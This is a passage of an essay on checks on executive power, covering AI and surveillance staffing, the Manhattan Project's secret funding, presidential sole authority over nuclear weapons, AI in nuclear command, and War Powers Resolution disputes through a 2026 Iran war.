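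Analysts were also potential witnesses. Comey and Goldsmith could stop part of Bush's program because it needed signatures, and reporters learned of the rest from people who worked on it or knew about it. If an agency needs ten people where it once needed a thousand, there are fewer who might refuse or talk. A large staff does not guarantee disclosure, though, since SHAMROCK had plenty of human readers and stayed secret for thirty years. AI could also help the overseers. The Justice Department has up to 180 days to audit an FBI search for information about an American, while a model could check every log entry the same evening. But the executive branch would run both the searches and the audits, and the FISA court would still depend on it to report the audit results.

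The rules assume that a person does the searching. *Katz*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* mainly govern how the government acquires information, and the 2024 law on Section 702 regulates FBI employees who search for an American by name. An analyst could instead have an AI model read the whole database and report anything suspicious, and the model might describe an American whom nobody had searched for. In its March ruling, the FISA court reportedly treated narrowing a set of results to one American's messages as a search for that person. If the same reasoning applies to a model's summary, the FBI would need approval before requesting the summary, when it could not yet know which American the summary would describe.

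## Nuclear weapons and the president's sole authority

An agency can hide a wiretap from Congress fairly easily because wiretaps cost little. The executive branch also hid the atomic bomb project, even though it required new factories, more than 100,000 workers and about $2 billion that only Congress could appropriate. Once the bomb existed, the president could destroy a city, and later a whole country, before Congress had time to meet. He has sole authority over nuclear weapons, meaning that he can order their use without anyone else's consent.

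### How Congress paid for a bomb it did not know about

On December 28, 1942, Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants for the Manhattan Project, the army's program to build an atomic bomb (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). The money came from two vague headings in the War Department's budget, one for the Corps of Engineers and one for "Expediting Production", according to a February 25 memorandum from the under secretary of war to Secretary of War Henry Stimson (Patterson, 1945).

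Stimson briefed a few congressional leaders on the Manhattan Project in 1944, and Congress authorized $800 million for it that year. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the number of legislators who knew its purpose at eight, while other accounts put it at seven. Many more members knew that something very expensive was under way. In February 1945, Patterson told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and was vital to winning the war. He declined to answer several questions, and the subcommittee did not object. Members also heard rumors of waste from constituents, since the project employed about 120,000 people.

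Two members of Congress pressed harder for information. Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee that investigated war spending and wanted to inspect the plant near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman learned what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, a member of the army spending subcommittee, told Patterson on February 24, 1945, that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson claimed not to know the nature of the project. He advised Stimson to show Engel the rough cost of land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested a tour for a few members "of outstanding discretion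 and reliability". Engel and four colleagues visited the Tennessee plant that spring.

The United States had good reason for secrecy, because it feared that Germany was building a bomb too. But Congress can't judge whether a program is worth its cost without knowing what the program is. To refuse the money, members would have had to risk defeating a project the president called essential. According to Atomic Archive, secrecy let General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Aftergood (2014) calls the project a template for later secret programs, with hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress. The project also led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, knew far more about it than Engel did.

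### The settlement of 1946

After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would control nuclear technology. The War Department drafted a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on October 3, 1945. It would have created a powerful commission close to the military and limited the president's ability to remove its members. Truman supported the bill at first but privately withdrew his endorsement after his staff realized how much authority he would lose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004).

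Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, offered an alternative in December. His bill gave control to a civilian agency whose members the president could remove, and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee the agency. The House passed an amended version on July 20, 1946, by 256 to 79, after rejecting a motion to send it back to the committee that had favored the military bill. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1.

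The Act set up a five-member Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the bombs as well as the factories. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each house, with at most five of each nine from the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Because the law required this, a president could not easily treat it as optional. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work.

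The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. It handled every bill on atomic energy, and its members settled any differences between the House and Senate versions. It employed about 20 people when most committees were limited to 10. From 1951, the executive had to submit some decisions to it and wait 30 days, so that Congress could block them. The committee pushed successfully for the hydrogen bomb and rescued the first nuclear submarine from opposition within the navy. When Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission under Dwight Eisenhower, withheld information, the committee fought him for years. Its senators confirmed his successor only after he promised to follow the committee's view of how to run the commission.

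The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had unusually good access to secrets, but only its own members benefited. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the country had or where it kept them. He found out after joining the joint committee in 1971. The joint committee was also a poor critic, because its members wanted more nuclear weapons, submarines and power stations. By the 1970s the public worried more about reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977, dividing its work among other committees.

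The joint committee solved much of the problem of knowledge that Engel had faced. It had no authority over the decision to use the weapons, and neither the Act nor any later statute gave Congress a part in that decision. (The 9/11 Commission later suggested the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, and there is now a proposal for a joint committee on AI.)

### From the generals to the president, and partly back

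The military order of July 25, 1945, for the first atomic attack also required the air force to drop more bombs as soon as they were ready. The crew that bombed Nagasaki on August 9 therefore needed no further order from Truman. The next day Groves reported that another bomb would be ready to drop in about a week. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote on the report that nobody was to use the bomb on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

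The president's sole authority grew out of this order, which restrained the armed forces. Truman defended the same principle in July 1948, when he refused the military's request to take custody of the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. He did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. While the commission held the bombs, an officer who wanted to use one without permission would have had to take it from another agency.

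Civilian custody of nuclear weapons ended within about a decade. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine bombs to the air force. Eisenhower moved most of the growing stockpile to the armed forces, because bombers on alert could not wait for a civilian to deliver the nuclear core and newer designs sealed the core inside the weapon.

Eisenhower also worried that a Soviet attack might kill him or cut his communications. In 1957 he approved advance delegation, which let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach the president in time. The commanders had detailed instructions by the end of 1959. John Kennedy left the arrangement in place, and Lyndon Johnson revised it in 1964. That same year, Johnson campaigned against Barry Goldwater's proposal to give NATO's commander more control over small nuclear weapons, without telling voters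 that commanders already held emergency authority. The government began declassifying the main documents in the 1990s. Whether any advance delegation remains in effect is secret.

Delegation made retaliation more certain, but it increased the number of people who might start a nuclear war by mistake. Coded locks reduced part of that risk. In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee toured NATO bases in Europe and were alarmed to find American bombs on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single young American soldier. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe, partly because of their report. This was some of the committee's best oversight, and it depended on access that no other committee had.

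The military did not always welcome the locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the air force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this. Until the 1990s, missile submarine crews could launch without a code from outside the vessel. The locks stop a thief or a rogue officer but not the president, whose order releases the codes.

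### What happens when the president gives the order

A military aide carrying a briefcase called the "football" stays near the president at all times. The president carries a card of identification codes called the "biscuit". The table combines the procedure described by the Congressional Research Service with published accounts by former launch officers. Some details are secret.

| Step | Who acts | Where someone could refuse |
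|---|---|---|
| Advice | The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and commanders brief the president by phone | They can object, but he does not need their agreement. If he is striking first, he need not consult them |
| Choice | The president picks a prepared war plan from a book in the football, or asks for a new one if he has time | The aide could stall, but has no legal power to stop him |
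| Identification | The president reads his code to an officer at the Pentagon | The officer could refuse, but another officer or command post could take over |
| Transmission | The Pentagon and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, send a short coded order | Strategic Command's head could question its legality, and the president could replace him |
| Launch | Crews check the code, unlock the weapons and turn their keys | One crew could refuse, but two of a squadron's five crews can launch all fifty of its missiles |

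The last row reflects an engineering choice. The Air Force designed the missile system so that no single crew could launch or prevent a launch. Crews see only a valid code and a plan number. They do not know why the president gave the order, and military lawyers have usually reviewed the plans in advance, so a crew has little basis for thinking an order is illegal.

The procedure is fast because a missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. After officers detect and assess an attack, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." But the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the same procedure applies when nobody has attacked and the president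 has days to think.

### Four tests of refusal

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an air force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles in California. He asked his instructors how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. Launch procedures verify that an order comes from the president but do not check his state of mind. The air force removed Hering from training, and a board of inquiry recommended discharging him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The board argued that he did not need to know the answer to do his job. Hering had not been given an order to launch, and he said he would have obeyed a lawful one. He lost his appeals and left the service.

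In the summer of 1974, Richard Nixon was facing impeachment and, by several accounts, drinking heavily. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any unusual order from the president, including a nuclear one. Soon after Nixon resigned that August, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had kept a close watch on orders to the military, and he later confirmed the outline of the story. But no written instruction has surfaced, and it is unclear exactly whom he told and what he said. Schlesinger had no legal power to make a president's nuclear order depend on his consent, so if the story is right, this check on the president was improvised and probably unlawful.

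On November 14, 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first hearing in decades on the president's nuclear authority. General Robert Kehler, who had led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, testified that officers must refuse an illegal order. If he had doubted that an order was legal, he said, he would have replied, "I have a question about this," and said he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said the president could order the defense secretary to overrule the commander or could find a new commander. The Congressional Research Service expects that legal doubts would more likely lead to discussion and a changed order than to outright refusal. That is plausible if the president is open to advice, but if the president is determined to proceed, a commander could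 delay the order for an unknown length of time.

The most recent case occurred on January 8, 2021, two days after Donald Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and told her colleagues that day that the two had discussed how to keep an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley then met with the officers who would handle a launch order. *Peril* (2021), by the reporters Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, says that he told the officers to involve him in any such order and had each one confirm it. Some Republicans accused him of inserting himself into the chain of command. Milley told the Senate that September that he had only reviewed the existing procedures. In a memorandum to Congress, he placed himself in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, and said he would join a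 conference to authenticate an order and make sure the president was fully informed.

The call, the meeting and the memorandum are well documented, but people dispute what Milley intended. The outcome of a real order would have depended on his intention. If he had insisted on a conference before anyone acted, he would have gained time to argue, but the president could have bypassed him.

In April 2026, a former CIA analyst claimed that General Dan Caine, the current chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes during the war with Iran. According to International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*, the White House called the claim false and nobody has corroborated it. It deserves no weight as evidence. No public record shows an American president ordering a nuclear strike since 1945, so no one knows how officers would respond to such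 an order.

### The argument over sole authority

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, makes the most sweeping case against the present system in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that nuclear weapons violate the Constitution in two ways. Congress cannot meaningfully declare a war that a president can start and finish in an afternoon. Governments also no longer need the consent of the many soldiers who once had to fight, a check she links to the Second Amendment's right to bear arms, because a few launch crews can now kill more people than those armies could. The Second Amendment argument has persuaded few lawyers, and Congress has funded the arsenal every year since 1946, so it is hard to say that Congress never consented to the weapons. Her observation about soldiers is stronger. A large army can refuse to fight, as Truman might have found if he had needed troops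 to keep the steel mills, but the missile force needs very few people and can bypass some of those who object.

The historian Alex Wellerstein shows from archival records that Truman and his successors concentrated the decision in the presidency to keep it from the military. They worried far more about a reckless general than about a reckless president. On his account, sole authority was a sensible way to restrain the military in 1945, but its designers never worked out what to do if the president himself was the danger. This history also weakens the claim that civilian control requires a single decision maker, because requiring a second civilian's consent would keep the generals out just as well.

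Defenders of the system reply that deterrence depends on speed and certainty. If an enemy thought it could block a launch by killing the defense secretary or exploiting a quarrel in Washington, it might gamble on striking first. Allies in Europe and Asia also rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons on their behalf, and requiring a vote in Congress would make that threat less believable. Defenders also argue that the risk of a mistaken launch is limited. The president does not have to launch on warning, because submarines would survive an attack, and in today's conditions he would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out strike. Critics point out that American warning systems raised several false alarms during the Cold War.

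The two sides disagree mainly about using nuclear weapons first, since most critics accept that nobody could consult Congress while missiles were in the air. The Los Angeles Times article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (June 2026) called for consultation with congressional leaders before any first use, unless Congress had declared war or an attack was truly imminent. It quoted Trump's post of April 7, during the Iran war, that "a whole civilization will die tonight". The exception for imminent attacks is difficult because a president who alone decides whether an attack is imminent could avoid consultation by declaring that one is.

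The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced repeatedly since 2017, would bar spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared a war and expressly authorized such a strike. Under the definition quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, a strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. The president can dismiss both officials. Read literally, the definition would also forbid a launch while enemy missiles were still on their way, which defenders of prompt response would never accept.

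Other, narrower bills have also been proposed. One would make it U.S. policy not to use nuclear weapons first, and one would require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if there is no declaration of war. The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act would require extra certification for some strikes. None has passed. The Markey-Lieu bill had 26 co-sponsors in the House and seven in the Senate in early 2025 but received no hearing, according to Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*.

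A president would probably argue that such a law invades his power as commander in chief. Lawfare's *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* describes the usual claim that Congress may not direct tactics, and notes that it is hard to say which laws do. Supporters could answer that Congress controls the money and writes the rules for the armed forces, and that deciding to start a nuclear war is not a tactical choice. Under Justice Jackson's scheme from the steel case, a president who defied the law would be acting with his power at its weakest. But no court could rule before the launch, so the law would depend on the officers who received the order. Today they would have to judge necessity and proportionality within minutes, but under the statute they could ask whether Congress had voted. A first strike without that vote would look much more like the patently illegal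 order that soldiers must refuse.

The question may become more urgent because the Pentagon is reportedly revising its nuclear guidance to put more emphasis on smaller weapons and limited strikes. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, wants to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options", according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*. With more such options, a president might more often consider using nuclear weapons first in situations that leave time to consult.

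### AI in nuclear command

The government already relies heavily on automation to detect missiles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says AI could improve how the government processes and verifies warnings and presents them to decision makers. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) says nuclear operations are not the Pentagon's priority for AI, though the Pentagon has begun using AI to protect the nuclear command network from cyberattack. The Pentagon is replacing much of that network, which by some estimates consists of 250 separate systems, so the choices engineers make now could last for decades.

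American policy is that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the United States proposed that all states keep human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control that decision. The following month Congress put a similar policy into the annual defense act. Under the provision, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The provision states a policy but includes no penalty or means of enforcement.

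Congress may adopt a binding rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Republicans accepted the text, which came largely from two senior Democrats. The text left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. Congress was still negotiating the final defense bill on November 28, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026).

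The ban would address the fear of a machine starting a war by itself, though nobody in the American government is openly proposing to allow that. AI could affect the decision much earlier, through the information that reaches the president. With ten minutes to decide, he cannot examine the sensor data and depends on other people's summary of it. On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American air defense command displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked directly with the radar stations and satellites, found nothing and called off the alert within minutes. An AI system might have caught the error sooner, or it might have produced a confident assessment that officers were reluctant to question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons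 Command* lists automation bias, the tendency to trust the machine, among the main hazards, along with false outputs and software that an enemy could exploit.

AI may also create pressure to act before an enemy does. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) describes military interest in predicting an enemy's launch and disabling the missiles on the ground. Much of the article's account is inferred from contracts and commanders' statements, so it is better evidence of what the military wants than of what its systems can do. A prediction that an enemy will soon launch gives a president a reason to strike first, and few people outside the program could check the prediction.

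Human control is also a limited safeguard, because a ban on letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons would still leave that decision to the president alone. The 2024 policy calls for human action in carrying out his order, but it does not specify how many people must act or whether they may refuse. The Pentagon could automate the work of the officers who authenticate and transmit the order, keep a few people to turn the launch keys, and still claim to follow the policy.

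## Remote warfare and Congress's power over war

A president could order and complete a nuclear strike before Congress could meet. Most wars last longer, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 was meant to force Congress to decide within about two months whether to authorize them. The law applies only to "hostilities" but does not define the word. Presidents of both parties have since argued that bombing people who cannot shoot back does not count as hostilities.

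### The War Powers Resolution

Congress enacted the War Powers Resolution on November 7, 1973, over Richard Nixon's veto, after years of undeclared war in Vietnam. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains how it works:

1. Unless Congress has declared war, the president must report to it within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities or into a situation where hostilities are imminent.
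2. After 60 days he must stop, unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation, extended the deadline or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States.
3. He may take up to 30 more days if he certifies that he needs them to withdraw the troops safely.
4. Congress can order the forces out sooner by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign.

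The 60-day clock reverses the president's usual advantage, because he is supposed to stop if Congress does nothing. But the clock runs only during hostilities, and in practice the president's own lawyers decide whether there are any. The 1973 House report defined hostilities broadly to include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975 lawyers at the State and Defense Departments offered Congress a narrower definition, in which American units are actively exchanging fire with an enemy, so the enemy must be able to fire back.

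The Supreme Court weakened the fourth step in 1983, when it ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overrule the executive with a vote that never goes to the president for signature or veto. Congress then created a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which do go to the president. Donald Trump vetoed one about Yemen in 2019 and another about Iran in 2020. The Senate had passed the Iran resolution 55 to 45, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 52*. Forcing a president to end a war this way therefore takes two thirds of both houses.

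### Libya, 2011

On March 19, 2011, American ships and submarines fired more than 100 cruise missiles at Libya's air defenses. The United Nations Security Council had authorized force to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army, but Congress had not. Barack Obama reported the operation to Congress two days later. NATO took command at the end of March, and the United States moved into a supporting role, refueling allied aircraft and gathering intelligence, but it also kept bombing. From late April it flew armed Predator drones, whose pilots could work from bases in the United States. By the end of June, American aircraft had flown 3,475 missions under NATO command and dropped weapons in 132 of them, and no American had died in combat.

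The 60 days ended on May 20, 2011. Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Justice Department's legal advice office, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, thought the operation amounted to hostilities. Obama instead accepted the view of his White House counsel, Robert Bauer, and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, that it did not. When Krass's office objected to George W. Bush's surveillance program in 2004, Bush backed down because senior officials were ready to resign. Nobody resigned in 2011, and Obama could choose which of his lawyers to follow.

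Koh defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on June 28. He argued that the operation fell short of hostilities because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using modest means. He pointed out that Libya's forces had not exchanged fire with Americans and that Congress in 1973 had been thinking of Vietnam. He did not claim that a drone strike can never be hostilities. Still, the statute applies when American forces enter hostilities, even if the soldiers they bomb cannot hurt them.

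Congress neither authorized the operation nor ended it. On June 3 the House voted 268 to 145 to criticize Obama for failing to justify the operation and rejected a withdrawal order, 148 to 265. On June 24 it refused to authorize the operation, 123 to 295, and then refused to cut off most of its funding, 180 to 238. The full Senate never voted on an authorization. The campaign continued until October 31.

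### Why fewer casualties weaken the check

If danger to Americans helps define hostilities, as Koh argued, then the more remotely the military conducts an operation, the less likely it is to start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock, however many people the operation kills.

The same technology also reduces the political pressure to end a war. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. At that rate, support would fall by about 30 points as casualties rose from 100 to 10,000, and a war without casualties would lose no support for this reason. The pattern comes from two wars fought largely by draftees, so it may not hold exactly today, but Congress has behaved roughly in line with it. After 18 American soldiers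 died in a battle in Somalia in October 1993, Congress set a date to cut off funding. In 1999 the United States bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo for 78 days, exceeding the 60-day limit, without losing anyone in combat, and Congress funded the operation.

### Why the courts stayed out

Members of Congress have tried to enforce the deadline in court. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015) recounts how Representative Tom Campbell, a California Republican, forced votes on Yugoslavia and then sued. The House rejected a declaration of war 427 to 2, tied 213 to 213 on authorizing the air strikes, and voted against ordering a withdrawal. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), a federal appeals court held that Campbell and his colleagues lacked standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury. The court reasoned that Congress could have banned the operation, refused to fund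 it or impeached the president, so members who had lost in Congress could not turn to judges instead. In 2011 a federal judge dismissed a similar suit over Libya.

Lawsuits on behalf of the people targeted have also failed. In 2010 reporters learned that the government had put Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born cleric in Yemen, on a list of people to kill. His father sued to prevent the killing. Judge John Bates dismissed the case in *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, holding that the father lacked standing and that the decision to target someone abroad was a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Bates admitted that this conclusion was "somewhat unsettling". A drone strike killed al-Aulaqi nine months after the ruling.

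Judges avoided these cases long before drones. In *Massachusetts v. Laird* (1970), the Supreme Court declined to consider whether the Vietnam War was constitutional (Root 2026, *Will SCOTUS Review the Iran War's Constitutionality?*). The steel companies won in 1952 because Harry Truman had seized their private property in the United States. Foreigners killed abroad rarely have a comparable claim that an American court will hear.

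### Boats in the Caribbean and the raid on Caracas

On September 2, 2025, the United States destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs, killing 11 people. By the end of the year, such strikes had killed more than 100. The Trump administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it said made the killings lawful. But when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out in early November, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, reportedly told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. He said that drones had carried out most of them, and that the ships that launched the drones were too far away for anyone on the boats to hurt an American.

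Gaiser's argument was Koh's with some of its limits removed. Koh had relied on a narrow mission under NATO and the United Nations as well as on the low risk to Americans. Gaiser's version could cover any one-sided bombing campaign, and it would cover more campaigns as weapons improved. It is also strange to treat the same killings as part of an armed conflict but not of hostilities, though the two terms come from different bodies of law.

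The Senate rejected a resolution on the boat strikes by 48 to 51 in October 2025 and one on Venezuela by 49 to 51 in November. In December, the House rejected a resolution on the boat strikes by 210 to 216 and one on Venezuela by 211 to 213. Congress had more success through its control of spending. The defense act signed that month held back a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the armed services committees the unedited videos of the strikes.

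On January 3, 2026, American special forces, supported by about 150 aircraft, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Five days later the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution against further action. Trump attacked the five Republicans who had supported it, and two of them changed sides. On January 14 the Senate ruled, 51 to 50, that no hostilities were under way, so the resolution had no right to a fast vote. Vice President JD Vance broke the tie. The term "hostilities" is undefined, which had already let presidents avoid a deadline and now let senators avoid a vote. The House then rejected its own version in a 215 to 215 tie. In April, Republican senators used the same maneuver to dismiss a resolution on the energy blockade of Cuba, 51 to 47, according to WTOP News' *Senate rejects attempt to end Trump's blockade of Cuba* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia,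 who has led the Democrats' efforts on war powers, argued that using the Coast Guard to blockade a country already amounted to hostilities.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026. It was too large for anyone to deny that it involved hostilities, so the administration argued instead that they had ended. The two sides reached a ceasefire on April 7. On May 1, as the 60 days ran out, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated". PolitiFact called this a novel argument and noted that fighting had continued periodically. American ships were also still blockading Iranian ports. When the ceasefire collapsed, Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted on July 7, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. Even if that started a new 60-day period,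 it ended in early September without authorization from Congress.

Democrats forced one vote after another. In the table, the first number is always the votes to restrain Trump.

| Date in 2026 | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 47–53 | |
| March 18 | 47–53 | |
| April 15 | 47–52 | |
| April 16 | | 213–214 |
| April 22 | 46–51 | |
| April 30 | 47–50 | |
| May 13 | 49–50 | |
| May 19 | 50–47, to advance | |
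| June 3 | | 215–208, passed |
| June 16 | 47–48 | |
| June 23 | 50–48, passed | |
| June 24 | 47–50 | |
| July 23 | 47–49 | 214–208, passed |
| July 30 | 49–50 | |
| September 15 | | 220–204, passed |
| September 24 | 49–50 | |
| November 19 | 48–51 | |

The House also rejected a measure on March 5, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026), and another in the weeks before June 3. PBS's *Senate Republicans again reject resolution to rein in Trump's Iran war* (2026) counted the Senate's April 15 vote as the fourth of the year, which implies that the Senate had rejected one more measure before that date. Several of the other Senate counts come from Voteview and ARLnow's *U.S. Senate · S.J.Res. 118* (2026). The House counts for June 3 and September 15 come from a legal complaint quoted in RadarOnline's *Trump's 'Annihilate Iran' Threat Comes Back to Haunt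 Him in Explosive Lawsuit* (2026).

The vote on June 23 was the first time since 1973 that both houses had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). Trump could not veto the measure because it was a concurrent resolution. Its sponsor, Representative Gregory Meeks of New York, called it binding, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that such resolutions are unconstitutional (*US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran*, East Idaho News, 2026). A White House official told ABC News that it had "no significance" because there were no hostilities to end (*Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026), but the bombing resumed two weeks later.

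The majority in the Senate lasted a day. On June 24 Trump berated Republican senators at a private lunch, and that night Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who had voted for the first resolution, helped block a second (ABC7 San Francisco, *In reversal, Senate votes to block war powers resolution*, 2026). The second was a joint resolution, which would have become law if Trump had signed it or Congress had overridden his veto. Cassidy had already lost his primary to an opponent Trump endorsed, so fear of losing his seat can't explain the switch.

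The war was unpopular even though few Americans had died in it. About six in ten midterm voters called it the wrong decision in a survey cited by WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*. By late November it had killed at least 23 American troops and more than 3,400 people in Iran, according to Common Dreams' *In 'Pioneering' Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault*. But Iran had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which raised fuel prices for American drivers. Although remote weapons protect soldiers, an enemy that can raise the price of fuel can still hurt consumers. Libya had much less ability to do this, and the people on the Caribbean boats had none.

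Republicans lost both houses in November, yet the Senate's next war powers vote went slightly worse for opponents of the war than September's. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who had voted for the September measure, voted against the new one. He told CBS News that the new measure was "just a statement from Congress" because it would not go to the president (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

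Two stronger checks were still available in early December. One was a funding ban. Nine Democratic senators proposed to bar the Pentagon from spending money on force against Iran, including the blockade, unless Congress authorizes it. As Banner and Backbone's *Nine Senate Democrats Move to Defund the Iran War by Dec. 11* (2026) explains, they had leverage because government funding was due to run out on December 11 and the 53 Republican senators could not reach the 60 votes needed for a stopgap bill on their own. Trump could veto a bill that contained the ban, but he would lose the money as well. Lebanon24's *صلاحيات الحرب*, an Arabic summary of a War on the Rocks article, notes that Congress used funding restrictions to end or limit American operations in Cambodia in 1973, Angola in 1976 and Somalia in 1993.

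The other check was the courts. On September 24 the political arm of the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional, citing injuries to its members' relatives in Iran (Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*). Eight Iranians who had lost relatives joined in November, and their lawyers asked for a quick ruling, but the court had not ruled by early December. Meeks wants the House itself to sue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Democrats will be able to arrange that in January. The House's case would be stronger than Campbell's because both houses voted for withdrawal this time, whereas the House voted against it in 1999. A judge could still respond that Congress should cut off funding instead of suing.

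### Presidents did this before drones

Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress, calling the war a police action, and more than 36,000 Americans died there. Ronald Reagan sent ground troops into Grenada in 1983 and George H. W. Bush sent them into Panama in 1989, also without authorization from Congress. If presidents bypassed Congress even when many American lives were at stake, technology seems to explain little about why they do so.

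The objection is right about how wars start, since presidents rarely needed drones to act without Congress. The raid on Caracas, for example, put American soldiers in a foreign capital. The Lebanon24 summary attributes Congress's weakness instead to most members' desire to keep the United States dominant abroad. They tolerate a president who uses force for that purpose and resist one who tries to bring troops home. Party loyalty matters too, as the votes on Iran show.

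Technology explains more about what happens afterward. The Korean War ruined Truman's popularity and helped Dwight Eisenhower, who promised to go to Korea and end the war, win in 1952. No comparable pressure built up over Libya or the boat strikes. The lawyers' argument in both cases also depended on technology, since neither Koh nor Gaiser could have made it about an army under fire. Iran is evidence against giving technology too much weight. Congress knew about the war and had months to act, and majorities in both houses voted to stop it, but the executive branch did not comply, after a dispute over whether the vote had any legal authority.

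### AI inside official secrecy

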